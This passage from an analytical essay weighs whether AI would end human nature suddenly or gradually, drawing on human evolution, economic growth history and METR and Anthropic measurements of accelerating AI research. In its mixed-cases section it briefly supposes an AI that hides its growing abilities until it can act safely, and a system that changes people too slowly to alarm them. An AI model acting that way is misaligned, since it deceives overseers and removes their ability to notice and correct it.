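The row on growth separates the versions least, because the sudden version allows two different patterns and the first also fits the gradual version. Early warnings also separate them poorly. In Christiano's picture, people can see for years that AI is transforming the world, and can test weaker systems and involve governments. In Yudkowsky's, most people may still think such AI is thirty years away. But a decade without warnings would fit both his view and the gradual version.

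Changes in people's bodies and minds are better evidence, because they can start to distinguish the two versions long before any end of human nature. If personality, emotion and attachment have changed steadily for fifty years, a later end would be gradual even if its last step were quick. If these traits haven't changed while machines have improved enormously, there is less support for the view that human nature ends through gradual alteration.

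The gradual version would also be false in its strict form if a large and lasting majority came to oppose the whole development because they thought it was ending human nature, whether or not the opposition succeeded. Jedlička's social singularity would be an extreme case. Protests against one product or one round of layoffs wouldn't be enough to refute the gradual version.

In the last row, the versions differ mainly in what would prevent people from reversing the change. After a sudden change, people may lack the power to reverse it. In a gradual one, they could stop taking a drug or remove an implant, but may see no reason to. Edited genes would pass to children, so a later generation could restore the original genes only if it had a record of them and wanted to.

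Both versions predict that AI will do more kinds of work, companies will spend more on it, some people will lose their jobs to it, and patients will welcome new treatments, so these developments can't show which version is right. An observation that both versions make equally likely leaves the odds between them unchanged, but it may still count against a third possibility, that human nature won't end at all.

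### Whether anyone can test an unnoticed change

The gradual version predicts that people won't notice human nature ending, so it seems impossible to confirm. If people did notice, the version would be wrong. Otherwise, nobody could report that it was right, and people's opinions would be the same as if nothing were happening.

Researchers could test the gradual version by measuring the change separately from people's opinion of it. Someone who loses their hearing over thirty years may be sure it is as good as ever, but comparing a new hearing test with one from their youth will show the loss. Researchers could likewise record typical human traits now, decide in advance how large a shift would count as an end, and repeat the measurements every generation. The gradual version would be confirmed if traits passed that limit while most people still denied that anything had ended.

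Such measurements can detect changes far too small to notice in daily life. If a trait shifts by 0.2 standard deviations in a generation, as in the earlier example, researchers could measure 1,000 randomly chosen people at the start and end of that generation. The standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, would be √(1/1,000 + 1/1,000), or about 0.045 standard deviations. The shift is more than four times as large, so the researchers would almost certainly find it. Keeping the test comparable is harder, since questions go out of date and people get used to being tested. A shift might also come from schooling or food rather than a change in inherited traits.

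The gradual version predicts that people won't notice human nature ending, so publishing the results of a test could make the prediction fail by drawing attention to the change. But people can also accept every figure and still call the change an improvement. Surveys would therefore have to ask both whether people have changed and whether human nature has ended.

The gradual version also needs a deadline, because otherwise its defenders can always say that the change has barely begun. At 0.2 standard deviations per 25-year generation, a trait would shift by 0.6 standard deviations in 75 years. If researchers found no shift near that size in any recorded trait, that would refute this pace but not a slower one.

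If the sudden version happens, any survivors could easily confirm it, but each year that passes without it lowers its probability only slightly. Suppose someone gives a sudden end within twenty years a 50 percent chance, spread evenly over the years. After ten years without one, 25 percent remains for a sudden end in the second decade, against 50 percent for no end in the period, so their probability of a sudden end should fall to one in three.

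### Mixed cases

The two versions don't cover every possibility. Slow change can end in a sudden break, as in Kasirzadeh's scenario, where small harms accumulate until society collapses. An AI that hides its growing abilities until it can act safely would produce the same pattern, and so would a society that delayed using AI in research and then changed its mind. Anyone who followed only the visible trends would think the gradual version was correct until the break came.

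The reverse is also possible, with machines changing suddenly and people slowly. If superintelligence arrived within a week and all parents from then on chose edited genes for their children, half the population would still be unedited forty years later, assuming that everyone lives to 80 and the number of births stays the same. Drugs and implants could change adults faster, but only if adults wanted them or were forced to use them. Everyone would know that superintelligence had arrived, but they might not notice over the following decades that human nature was ending.

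Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, gives a reason to think that a fast takeoff could leave daily life fairly calm. The speed of takeoff refers to how quickly AI systems become more intelligent, though people tend to picture an explosion in the world around them. A far more intelligent system would also act with more information, insight and skill. If its designers had given it the right goals and made sure those goals stayed stable, it would change the world more carefully than a system only slightly better than people, so a fast takeoff would disrupt less than a slow one.

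Much depends on that condition. Sarma says that a slow takeoff may give people a chance to intervene if the first systems have serious flaws. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reaches the opposite conclusion to his, partly because time during takeoff is worth more than time before it. Both positions can hold, since a fast takeoff could be better with sound systems and much worse with flawed ones. But nobody can be sure beforehand which kind they have, so Sarma's argument is a weak reason to want a fast takeoff. It does show that a calm world is poor evidence of a slow takeoff. A skilful system could also change people at a pace that never alarmed them.

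In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, expects a combination of this sort. He says that takeoff has started and that AI may soon do a decade's worth of research in a year or even a month. Yet he expects living through it to be "impressive but manageable", because people get used to each wonder and soon ask for the next. He predicts that whole classes of jobs will disappear, but that people in the 2030s will still love their families, play games and swim in lakes. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi objects that Altman is trying to convince readers that everything will be fine, when by default it clearly won't be.

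Altman supports his picture with the shape of the curve, which he says always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. The curve looks this way on every date, as Kurzweil's exponential does, so how it looks now isn't evidence that takeoff has started or that the next stretch will be as manageable as the last. If AI speeds up research as much as Altman expects, the curve will also become steeper than an exponential.

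Altman predicts the least change in people themselves. He thinks many will choose to live much as they do now, while some "plug in" through brain-computer interfaces. Human nature would then continue among those who declined. Because they would live alongside people who had accepted, the change would be easier to notice than if everyone changed together.

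## Evidence from history and human evolution

Human life has changed drastically at least three times. Over hundreds of thousands of years, our ancestors became people who talk, trade and make art. About 10,000 years ago some people began farming, and in the past three centuries industry has spread over most of the world. These precedents can show how fast such a transformation happens, and whether it changes people's typical traits or only how they live. Only the origin of our species certainly changed those traits, since it produced them.

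### How human nature began

Yudkowsky uses the step from ape to human as a precedent for a sudden takeoff. Chimpanzees have roughly four times as many neurons as rhesus monkeys, and humans have roughly four times as many as chimpanzees. According to Astral Codex Ten, he argues that the first increase changed little, while the second led to language, mathematics and spaceships. But the second increase took about seven million years, and the species in between had only some human abilities. *Homo erectus*, for instance, probably had language but no mathematics.

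The seven-million-year step from apes to humans looks fast only when scaled to the history of AI. If 500 million years of animal evolution correspond to AI's history since 1955, seven million years correspond to about one year of AI research, though the blog calls this comparison forced. Christiano adds that evolution wasn't selecting apes for skill at technology or science, so a small change could greatly improve both. AI companies do want useful machines, so he expects them to find such gains early.

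Archaeologists have had a similar dispute about the last part of the process. Many used to think that modern behaviour appeared in a burst 40,000 to 50,000 years ago, when ornaments, cave art and well-made bone tools became common in Europe. The anthropologist Richard Klein proposed that a mutation affecting the brain had made the burst possible. In a 2020 essay for the foundation Open Philanthropy, the economist David Roodman gives the same dates in passing for the evolution of language.

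Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks (2000), in *The Revolution That Wasn't*, answered that archaeologists had generalised from Europe, where modern humans arrived late and brought these habits with them. In Africa, blades, bone tools, pigments, fishing and long-distance exchange appear tens of thousands of years earlier, at sites far apart in place and time. People seem to have developed modern behaviour piece by piece. Later finds mostly support this view. At Blombos Cave in South Africa, archaeologists found pieces of ochre engraved with a crosshatched pattern more than 70,000 years ago. At Olorgesailie in Kenya, a team that included Brooks found that people used pigments and carried obsidian over tens of kilometres about 300,000 years ago.

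Genetic evidence also makes a late mutation less likely. Some living populations began to separate well over 100,000 years ago, yet all of them have language, music and ornament. A mutation from 50,000 years ago would have had to spread to every one of them afterwards.

Still, beads and tools show what people did, which may be less than they could do. A burst of art could come from larger groups with the same minds as before, just as the smartphone didn't require a new brain. A patchy record of behaviour therefore doesn't prove that human nature arose gradually. But it can hardly have arisen fast enough for anyone living through the change to notice. By the earlier calculation, a mutation that gave its carriers a 10 percent advantage would need about 3,600 years to spread from one person in a million to half the population, so even Klein's burst would have been too slow.

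### What farming and industry did to people

The economic historian DeLong (2026) writes in *WEEK 2*, the notes for a graduate course, that people who gave up hunting and gathering for grain became "shorter, sicker, and more unequal". From about 5000 BC to 1500, better technology mostly increased the population rather than improving people's lives. The loss of height was largely due to food and disease, and people in industrial countries have since grown taller again. A bodily trait can therefore change greatly and change back while the genes behind it stay much the same.

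The change was also uneven. The chapter *Ten Thousand Years of Prehistory* points out that while residents of Abu Hureyra, in what is now Syria, were cultivating cereals, almost everyone else was still gathering and hunting. Foraging societies survived until recently throughout Australia and in large parts of the Americas, Africa and Asia.

This unevenness allows a rough test. If farming had ended human nature, people from farming societies should differ in their typical traits from people whose ancestors never farmed. They differ in some ways, such as how well adults digest milk. But both groups have language, grief, jealousy and a preference for their own kin, and a child born to foragers can grow up to be a surgeon. The traits that Fukuyama most wants to protect seem to have survived farming.

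Industry changed daily life at least as much. In *As Cosma Shalizi Says the Singularity*, DeLong says that the rhythm of work even in the oldest professions would be almost unrecognisable to our ancestors, and that home life and consumption changed too. He divides the change into two stages, which together span 260 years, or about ten generations. The British Industrial Revolution opened up the possibilities from 1750 to 1870, and the period from 1870 to 2010 set the patterns in which the human world will probably grow.

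### Selection in the last 10,000 years

Ancient DNA allows a finer test than comparing foragers with farmers. Researchers read the genes of people who died at known dates and look for variants that became steadily more or less common. They have to separate selection from migration, because a variant can also spread when people who carry it move in.

The number of signs of selection found has depended heavily on sample size. In 2015, Iain Mathieson and colleagues studied the DNA of 230 ancient people from Europe and western Asia and found 12 places in the genome with strong signs of selection. In the 2024 preprint *Pervasive findings of directional selection realize the promise of ancient DNA to elucidate human adaptation*, Ali Akbari and colleagues compared the DNA of 8,433 people who had lived in the same broad region over the past 14,000 years with that of 6,510 living people and found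 347 such places. The main genetic risk factor for coeliac disease, for example, rose in frequency from almost zero to about 20 percent in 4,000 years. One variant that raises the risk of tuberculosis became more common for about 2,500 years and then rare again, so selection doesn't always continue in one direction.

Many traits depend on thousands of genetic variants, each with a tiny effect. Researchers add up these effects to get a score that predicts the trait in people today. Akbari and colleagues found that the score for body fat fell by about one standard deviation in 10,000 years. They also found selection for combinations of variants that today go with higher intelligence test scores, more schooling and a lower risk of schizophrenia.

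The claim that human nature did not change until modern technology is therefore false if it refers to inherited traits. But the change was very slow. Ten thousand years is 400 generations of 25 years, so a change of one standard deviation over that time averages 0.0025 standard deviations per generation, an eightieth of the drift in the earlier numerical example. At that rate, the first farmers and people today would overlap by about 62 percent on this one score, and the first farmers and people 10,000 years from now would overlap by about 32 percent.

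The evidence about minds is weaker than the evidence about diet and disease. Genetic scores for schooling come from people who went to school, which hardly anyone did for most of the period, so nobody knows how the same variants affected a Bronze Age herder. The samples also come from one part of the world, and the method could mistake some effects of migration for selection. Harari's claim that the deep structures of the mind have stayed the same since biblical times may therefore be roughly right, if "the same" allows a small shift in the average.

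### Hanson's growth modes

World output leaves out what people are like, but economists can estimate it, very roughly, much further back than they can measure any trait. Hanson has used it to look for patterns in the speed of past transformations. Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) describes the last two million years as three periods, or growth modes, in each of which output doubled at a fairly steady rate. He gives rounded figures for general readers in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*:

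| Mode | Output doubled about every | Doublings | How long the switch to it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 250,000 years | 9 | Not estimated |
| Farming | 900 years | 7 | A few millennia |
| Industry | 15 years | 10 so far | A few centuries |

Each new mode was 60 to 250 times as fast as the one before. Hanson expects another jump of this size to make the economy double every week to every month. (Dividing 15 years by 60 and by 250 gives three months and three weeks. His shorter figures fit the 6.3-year doubling time that his preferred model gives for industry once it fully dominates.) Within three years of the first noticeable change, output would be doubling annually, and within another two it could grow a millionfold.

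Whether these precedents favour the sudden or the gradual version depends on how one measures a switch. In years, both were gradual, since even the faster one took about ten generations. Hanson compares each switch with the doubling time of the mode it replaced. If "a few" means three, the switch to farming took about 1 percent of a hunting-era doubling, and the switch to industry took a third of a farming-era doubling. The same shares of the economy's current doubling time of 15 years are about two months and five years. So history supports the sudden version only if transformations get shorter as the economy doubles faster. People's lives and childhoods have not shortened as the economy sped up, which is a reason to doubt that changes in people would follow the same rule.

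Hanson explains why the switch to industry was smoother than the switch to farming with a formula for combining the output of an old mode, x, and a new one, y:

C = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

When a is 1, the two add up. When a is large, C is close to the larger of the two, so the new mode takes over quickly once it gets ahead. When a is close to 0, each makes the other more productive and the switch is slow. The best-fitting value of a is 2.4 for farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and 0.094 for industry. Better farming freed workers for industry, and farmers could often use technology that industry had developed.

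In this fit, industry overtakes the older mode only in 2020, so a good part of the modern economy oddly has to count as old. Hanson also tested his models by using data up to 1900 to predict growth in the twentieth century. Output grew 37-fold. A simpler model, which adds up four exponentials, predicted 35-fold growth, while the model he prefers predicted only 22-fold. If industry lasts for as many doublings as hunting or farming did, the next switch should already have come, in 1976 or 1996. Hanson gets a date of 2072 only by comparing industry with the growth of animal brains, which doubled about 16 times before people appeared.

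### One accelerating curve

Roodman reads much the same history as a single accelerating process. His model lets growth rise with the size of the economy and adds random shocks, such as plagues and wars. When the model is fitted to output from 10,000 BC to 2019, its projected output becomes infinite in about 2047, give or take 16 years. He doesn't believe this forecast, and calls it a paradox that good models of the past predict an impossible future.

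When Roodman fits his model only to earlier data, actual output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 is above the 90th percentile of its predictions each time, so the nineteenth century looks like a real break. Since 1990, growth has been slower than the model predicts. *Hyperbolic growth*, a post that lists the doubling times of world output, shows the same slowdown. Doubling times fell from 1,000 years to 15 by 1975, but the next doubling took 20 years and the one after that has taken longer.

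These readings also lead to different forecasts. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* notes that someone who believes in separate modes may expect slower growth for now, and then perhaps a jump. A later report for Open Philanthropy argues that 120 years of steady growth can't rule out such a jump, though it lists the objection that 30 percent annual growth is far outside anything on record.

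### The doomsday equation

One accelerating trend has already run its course. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population over two thousand years. They reasoned, as IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) explains, that people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population can grow faster instead of running into limits. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene (2025)* gives their result as

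P(t) = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The population becomes infinite late in 2026. They chose 13 November as a joke, because it is von Foerster's birthday, according to *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions (2025)*. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that he did not believe the prediction literally and wanted to draw attention to birth control.

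The equation's results stayed close to the actual world population for decades, giving 2.8 billion people for the start of 1960 and 5.6 billion for the start of 1994. For the start of 2026 it gives about 205 billion, while the actual population is about 8.3 billion.

Sources disagree about when the trend broke. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* dates the break to the late 1970s, and IBTimes UK to about 1993. Willms (2010), in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that the population was still above the equation's prediction in 1994. Most of the disagreement disappears if we separate the population's size from its growth rate. To stay on the curve, the population had to grow by 1.7 percent in 1968, 2.1 percent in 1980 and 3 percent in 1994. Actual growth peaked at 2.1 percent in 1968, by Roodman's account, and has since halved. Growth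 was therefore too slow for the curve by 1980 at the latest, but the population was already above the curve and took more than a decade to fall back to it, so anyone who looked only at the total would have missed the break.

Better medicine, hygiene and food had driven population growth by keeping more children alive. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says that von Foerster's team missed this. Once more children survived, families had fewer, especially as people moved to cities and contraception spread. The United Nations now expects the population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084 and then fall. The predicted runaway growth depended on how many children people wanted, and they came to want fewer. People could similarly choose to slow AI, but only while they still control its development.

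### How good the old numbers are

The population figures behind this work are poor. Many come from the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who admitted that they had occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky". The economic historian Guinnane argues in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* that their figures for most countries before 1500 are little more than guesses. McEvedy and Jones also often inferred a country's population from what they thought of its economy, so using the figures to measure economic growth is close to circular.

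A plausible error in the estimates can remove the pattern. According to the estimates in *Hyperbolic growth*, output doubled once between AD 1 and 1000. If the true figure for AD 1 was twice the estimate, output didn't grow at all over that period, and if it was half the estimate, output doubled every 500 years.

Hanson's hunting mode has even less evidence behind it. Only two of the 54 data points in his series are older than 10,000 BC. The first is a genetic estimate of about 10,000 people two million years ago. The second, about half a million people, comes from a separate estimate covering a span of 500,000 years, which Hanson enters at 750,000 BC. He also assumes that people lived near subsistence for most of the period, so what he calls output is mainly population. In a discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, one participant who has modelled the data concedes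 that they are so bad that advanced mathematics may add little to a verbal argument.

The evidence for a speedup during the Industrial Revolution is stronger, because the records are better and the change was so large. Output doubled faster in 1960 than in 1760, whatever the exact figure for AD 1. There is good evidence that growth can speed up enormously, but only weak evidence that it does so by a regular factor or on a schedule.

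### A very small sample

Even perfect data would include only two switches between growth modes. Astral Codex Ten describes people in the takeoff debate trading precedents, a habit known as "reference class tennis". Takeoff should be slow if AI resembles farming or industry and fast if it resembles the step from ape to human or the nuclear bomb, but the precedents don't show which comparison is right.

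The switch to industry is enough to refute the claim that economic growth can never speed up by a factor of 60, but two cases are very weak evidence of how often something happens. If every great transformation had an even chance of ending human nature, there would still be a one-in-four chance that farming and industry both left it in place. Their record is therefore quite compatible with a high risk from the next transformation.

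Our reading of the record is also biased, because we are products of the changes we are judging. If farming had replaced one set of typical traits with another, we would call the new set human nature and regard earlier foragers as not yet fully human. Evidence from surviving foragers and ancient DNA helps correct this bias, so it is more reliable than our sense that people have always been much the same.

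### Whether the Singularity has already happened

The statistician Cosma Shalizi's *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010) argues, half seriously, that the Singularity has already happened. He identifies it with the Industrial Revolution, or the long nineteenth century, and says it was over by the end of 1918. In his account, everything people expect of a Singularity has occurred. Technology grew exponentially and in ways that even geniuses could not predict, and this transformed ecology, society and people's mentality. Railways and telegraphs overcame old limits of space and time, and people embraced a fusion with machines. Markets and bureaucracies are already vast, inhuman networks that process information and keep expanding.

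Shalizi's case is strong under Ulam's definition of the Singularity, the weakest one, because human affairs as people knew them in 1750 did not continue. It fails under Vinge's definition, which requires superhuman intelligence, since Shalizi says that markets and bureaucracies are "not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence". They often treat people as expendable, which resembles displacement, but they have depended on human clerks, buyers and soldiers, who could strike, desert or vote. The change took more than a century, which is too slow for the sudden version of the end of human nature. It doesn't fit the gradual version either, because people noticed it from the start, as the Luddites showed.

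His list includes a change in mentality but doesn't mention human nature. Inherited traits had little time to change in the five or six generations from 1780 to 1918. At the pace of the body-fat score, a trait would have moved by about 0.014 standard deviations, or by only 0.14 under selection ten times as strong. People in 1918 had new habits, ideas and fears, but a child born in 1780 could have learned all of them.

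If Shalizi is right that the Industrial Revolution was a Singularity, then a Singularity can leave human nature in place. Even someone who rejects his use of the word has to accept that the Industrial Revolution transformed the world without ending human nature. Writers who expect the next transformation to end it therefore can't rely on the size or speed of the change. They must explain why it would change people's inherited traits when the last one did not.

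Steam engines changed people's surroundings, but factory owners still had to employ people as they were. Employers who needed more patient workers could train or punish them, but could not edit their genes or copy their minds. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, includes a similar limit in his theory of growth. He argues that in normal times human nature determines how much capital people supply, because they are impatient and save only if the return is high enough. Industrial growth took place within that limit. Technology that made people more patient, or replaced them with uploads chosen for their patience, would remove it, and no earlier transformation shows what would happen then.

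## Evidence from measurements of AI progress

Tests of AI systems might show whether machines have begun to speed up their own improvement, which economic history can't show. The evidence would be doublings that each take less time than the one before. Fast progress alone isn't enough, because steady exponential growth can also be fast.

### METR's time horizon

METR rates AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long a skilled person needs. It first times people on software tasks. According to a review on emptysqua.re, METR paid these people extra for speed or success, gave them at most eight hours, and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. It then gives the same tasks to AI models and fits a curve to each model's success rates, which generally fall as tasks get longer. The length at which the curve crosses 50 percent is the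 model's time horizon. A model with a horizon of one hour completes about half of the tasks that take a person an hour, though it may need only minutes for each.

Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR combined three sets of tasks because no single test suits both a model that can barely write a paragraph and one that writes complex programs. The easiest tasks take a person one second, and experts can make progress on the hardest in eight hours.

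METR's January 2026 figure for GPT-4 is 3.5 minutes. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's estimates for three later models, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the one for Claude Mythos Preview:

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | Average doubling time since the model above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6 months |
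| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 4 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours | Unknown |

These figures suggest that the doubling time is getting shorter, as an intelligence explosion requires, but they are too uncertain to confirm it. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. Starting from GPT-5's 3 hours, the low end implies a doubling every eight months, slower than the long-term trend, and the high end implies one every six weeks.

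Published doubling times differ too. METR's original estimate, for models since 2019, was about seven months. Anthropic says the figure has fallen to roughly four months. METR's January 2026 update gave 89 days for the period since 2024. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* gives a growth rate of tenfold a year in its full title, which is a doubling every 3.6 months.

Whether progress appears to be accelerating depends largely on which models one compares. Anthropic illustrates its claim of acceleration with three of its own models, released about a year apart, which could do tasks of 4 minutes, an hour and a half, and 12 hours. Task length grew 22-fold in the first year and eightfold in the second, so these three models taken alone suggest that growth slowed.

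Progress could still be quick enough for the sudden version without accelerating. Going from 16 hours to 2,000, roughly a working year, takes seven doublings. These would take 28 months at four months each, and only about four years at seven months each. If the first took four months and each later one took 0.8 times as long as the one before, all seven would take about 16 months.

### Why long horizons are hard to measure

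To find the upper limit of a model's ability, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, and METR said that Mythos Preview was at the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. The result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 depended heavily on how METR detected and treated some of the runs. METR did that evaluation under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published account.

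Another set of tests has the same problem. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes tasks that a model must solve without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solves so many of them that the estimate of its time horizon ranges from 8 minutes to an hour. Even 8 minutes is longer than the 7 minutes that forecasters using the same tests had expected by 2028, which is some evidence of acceleration on this measure.

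Critics also dispute what a horizon means. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that succeeding half the time is a low bar and that METR's tasks cover only software. Raising the bar from 50 to 80 percent success cuts Claude Opus 4.5's horizon from 4 hours and 49 minutes to 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that METR timed a small and biased sample of people, and that its tasks are unrealistic because a computer can score all of them, none involves working with others, and mistakes rarely have consequences.

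These objections weaken claims about what AI can do today more than claims about how fast it improves. If tidy tasks make every model's horizon ten times too long, the doubling time is still correct. The doubling time would be wrong if untidiness mattered more in longer tasks, which is plausible because long projects involve more people and their goals can change.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

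The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests, so it can keep rising after models have mastered any one of them. Epoch AI, the research organisation that compiles it, found that the best score rose about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. Epoch later estimated a rate of 14 points a year for the period since September 2024. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Progress therefore sped up once and has been fairly steady since.

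A steady rise on this index still means rapid growth in ability. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives the rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's horizon at 80 percent success. At 15 points a year, the horizon doubles every four months, as in Anthropic's estimate. (The rule comes from models that METR tested, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation.)

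Epoch tests for acceleration by comparing a straight line with a line that has a break, separate lines for reasoning models and others, and several curves that bend upwards throughout. A single break can come from one advance, such as training models to reason step by step before they answer, while a feedback loop that keeps getting stronger should keep bending the curve upwards. So far, the public scores look more like a single break.

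### The pace inside Anthropic

The public scores leave out models that companies have built but not released. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

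The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's earlier estimate was 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's estimate is higher because it includes unreleased models. Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace.

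In its public risk report of August, Anthropic put the speedup from AI at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in a private version of the report. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

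The acceleration may be smaller than it looks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate of the speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other analysis choices, and is 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. Naam thinks that much of the public acceleration came from Anthropic catching up with its rivals. METR says that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow.

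METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and the pace without its help would be about 1.2. On this simple reading, AI alone has not quite doubled the pace. METR's Ajeya Cotra nevertheless concludes, in a remark Zvi quotes, that Anthropic seems to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. Other spending might have. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the change.

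Nobody outside can check METR's conclusion properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says that publishing it would give away commercial secrets and help other companies go faster. Anthropic also had reasons to want both a high figure and a low one. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors like fast progress, but a high figure would be awkward because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just called for a slowdown. METR relies on donations and took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work.

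Even if the pace has doubled, it may not double again. Five years at twice the old pace would bring ten years' worth of progress, while five years in which the pace doubled every year would bring 62. METR saw no sign that a shortage of ideas, data or computing power would stop further progress within twelve months, but it isn't confident in that finding because its view of these limits changed several times during the assessment. A single doubling is also compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate that the loop does not yet sustain itself.

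### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic's figures for its own work are the most dramatic. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer there now adds eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In September, Anthropic reported that, according to ratings by its own models, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", under human supervision, had risen from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August.

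In informal polls in October, staff estimated that the latest internal model made them about twelve times as productive. METR considers this very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's. The estimate is still compatible with a doubled overall pace. If about 45 percent of the process doesn't speed up at all, making the rest twelve times as fast doubles the pace of the whole.

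Claude does best when somebody else has set the goal. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up the code that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. In a more open-ended experiment, Claude agents looked for ways to let a weaker model supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23 percent of the gap between poor and ideal supervision in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. But the method did not work cleanly on full-sized models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

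A model's ability to choose the next step in research is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone off course and asked its models to suggest a better step. Opus 4.5 beat the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026. Because Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, the results show that models are improving but not that they have better judgement than researchers. The results also rely on another Claude model to judge which step was better.

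In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had reached an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks lasting a few days under human direction. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) adds that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

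Naam uses Google's and OpenAI's own data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. He finds that the time horizon, the length of task AI can complete with 80 percent success, is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusts OpenAI's figure upwards for unclear tasks and faulty tools. Horizons projected from the Epoch index are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure. If the real-world horizon doubled every four months, it would reach that length in about 20 months, so the growth rate matters more than the gap. But Naam finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts implied.

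His data come from actual work, which makes them more relevant than benchmarks. But researchers may give AI messier tasks as it improves, which would hold down its success rate even as its ability rose.

Independent tests also show a large gap between carrying out research and doing it well. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 questions from two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A second run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two papers are too few to estimate a failure rate, and the original authors may have been harsh on work that competed with their own.

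METR has also put a price on the small gains that AI made in the public contest to train a small language model quickly. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, people spend about $2,500 on each 1 percent gain in speed. METR estimated the budget up to which each of six AI models would be cheaper than people, and the estimates ranged from $0 to $3,300. Even the best model was therefore cheaper only for gains of up to a little more than 1 percent.

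### Growth in revenue

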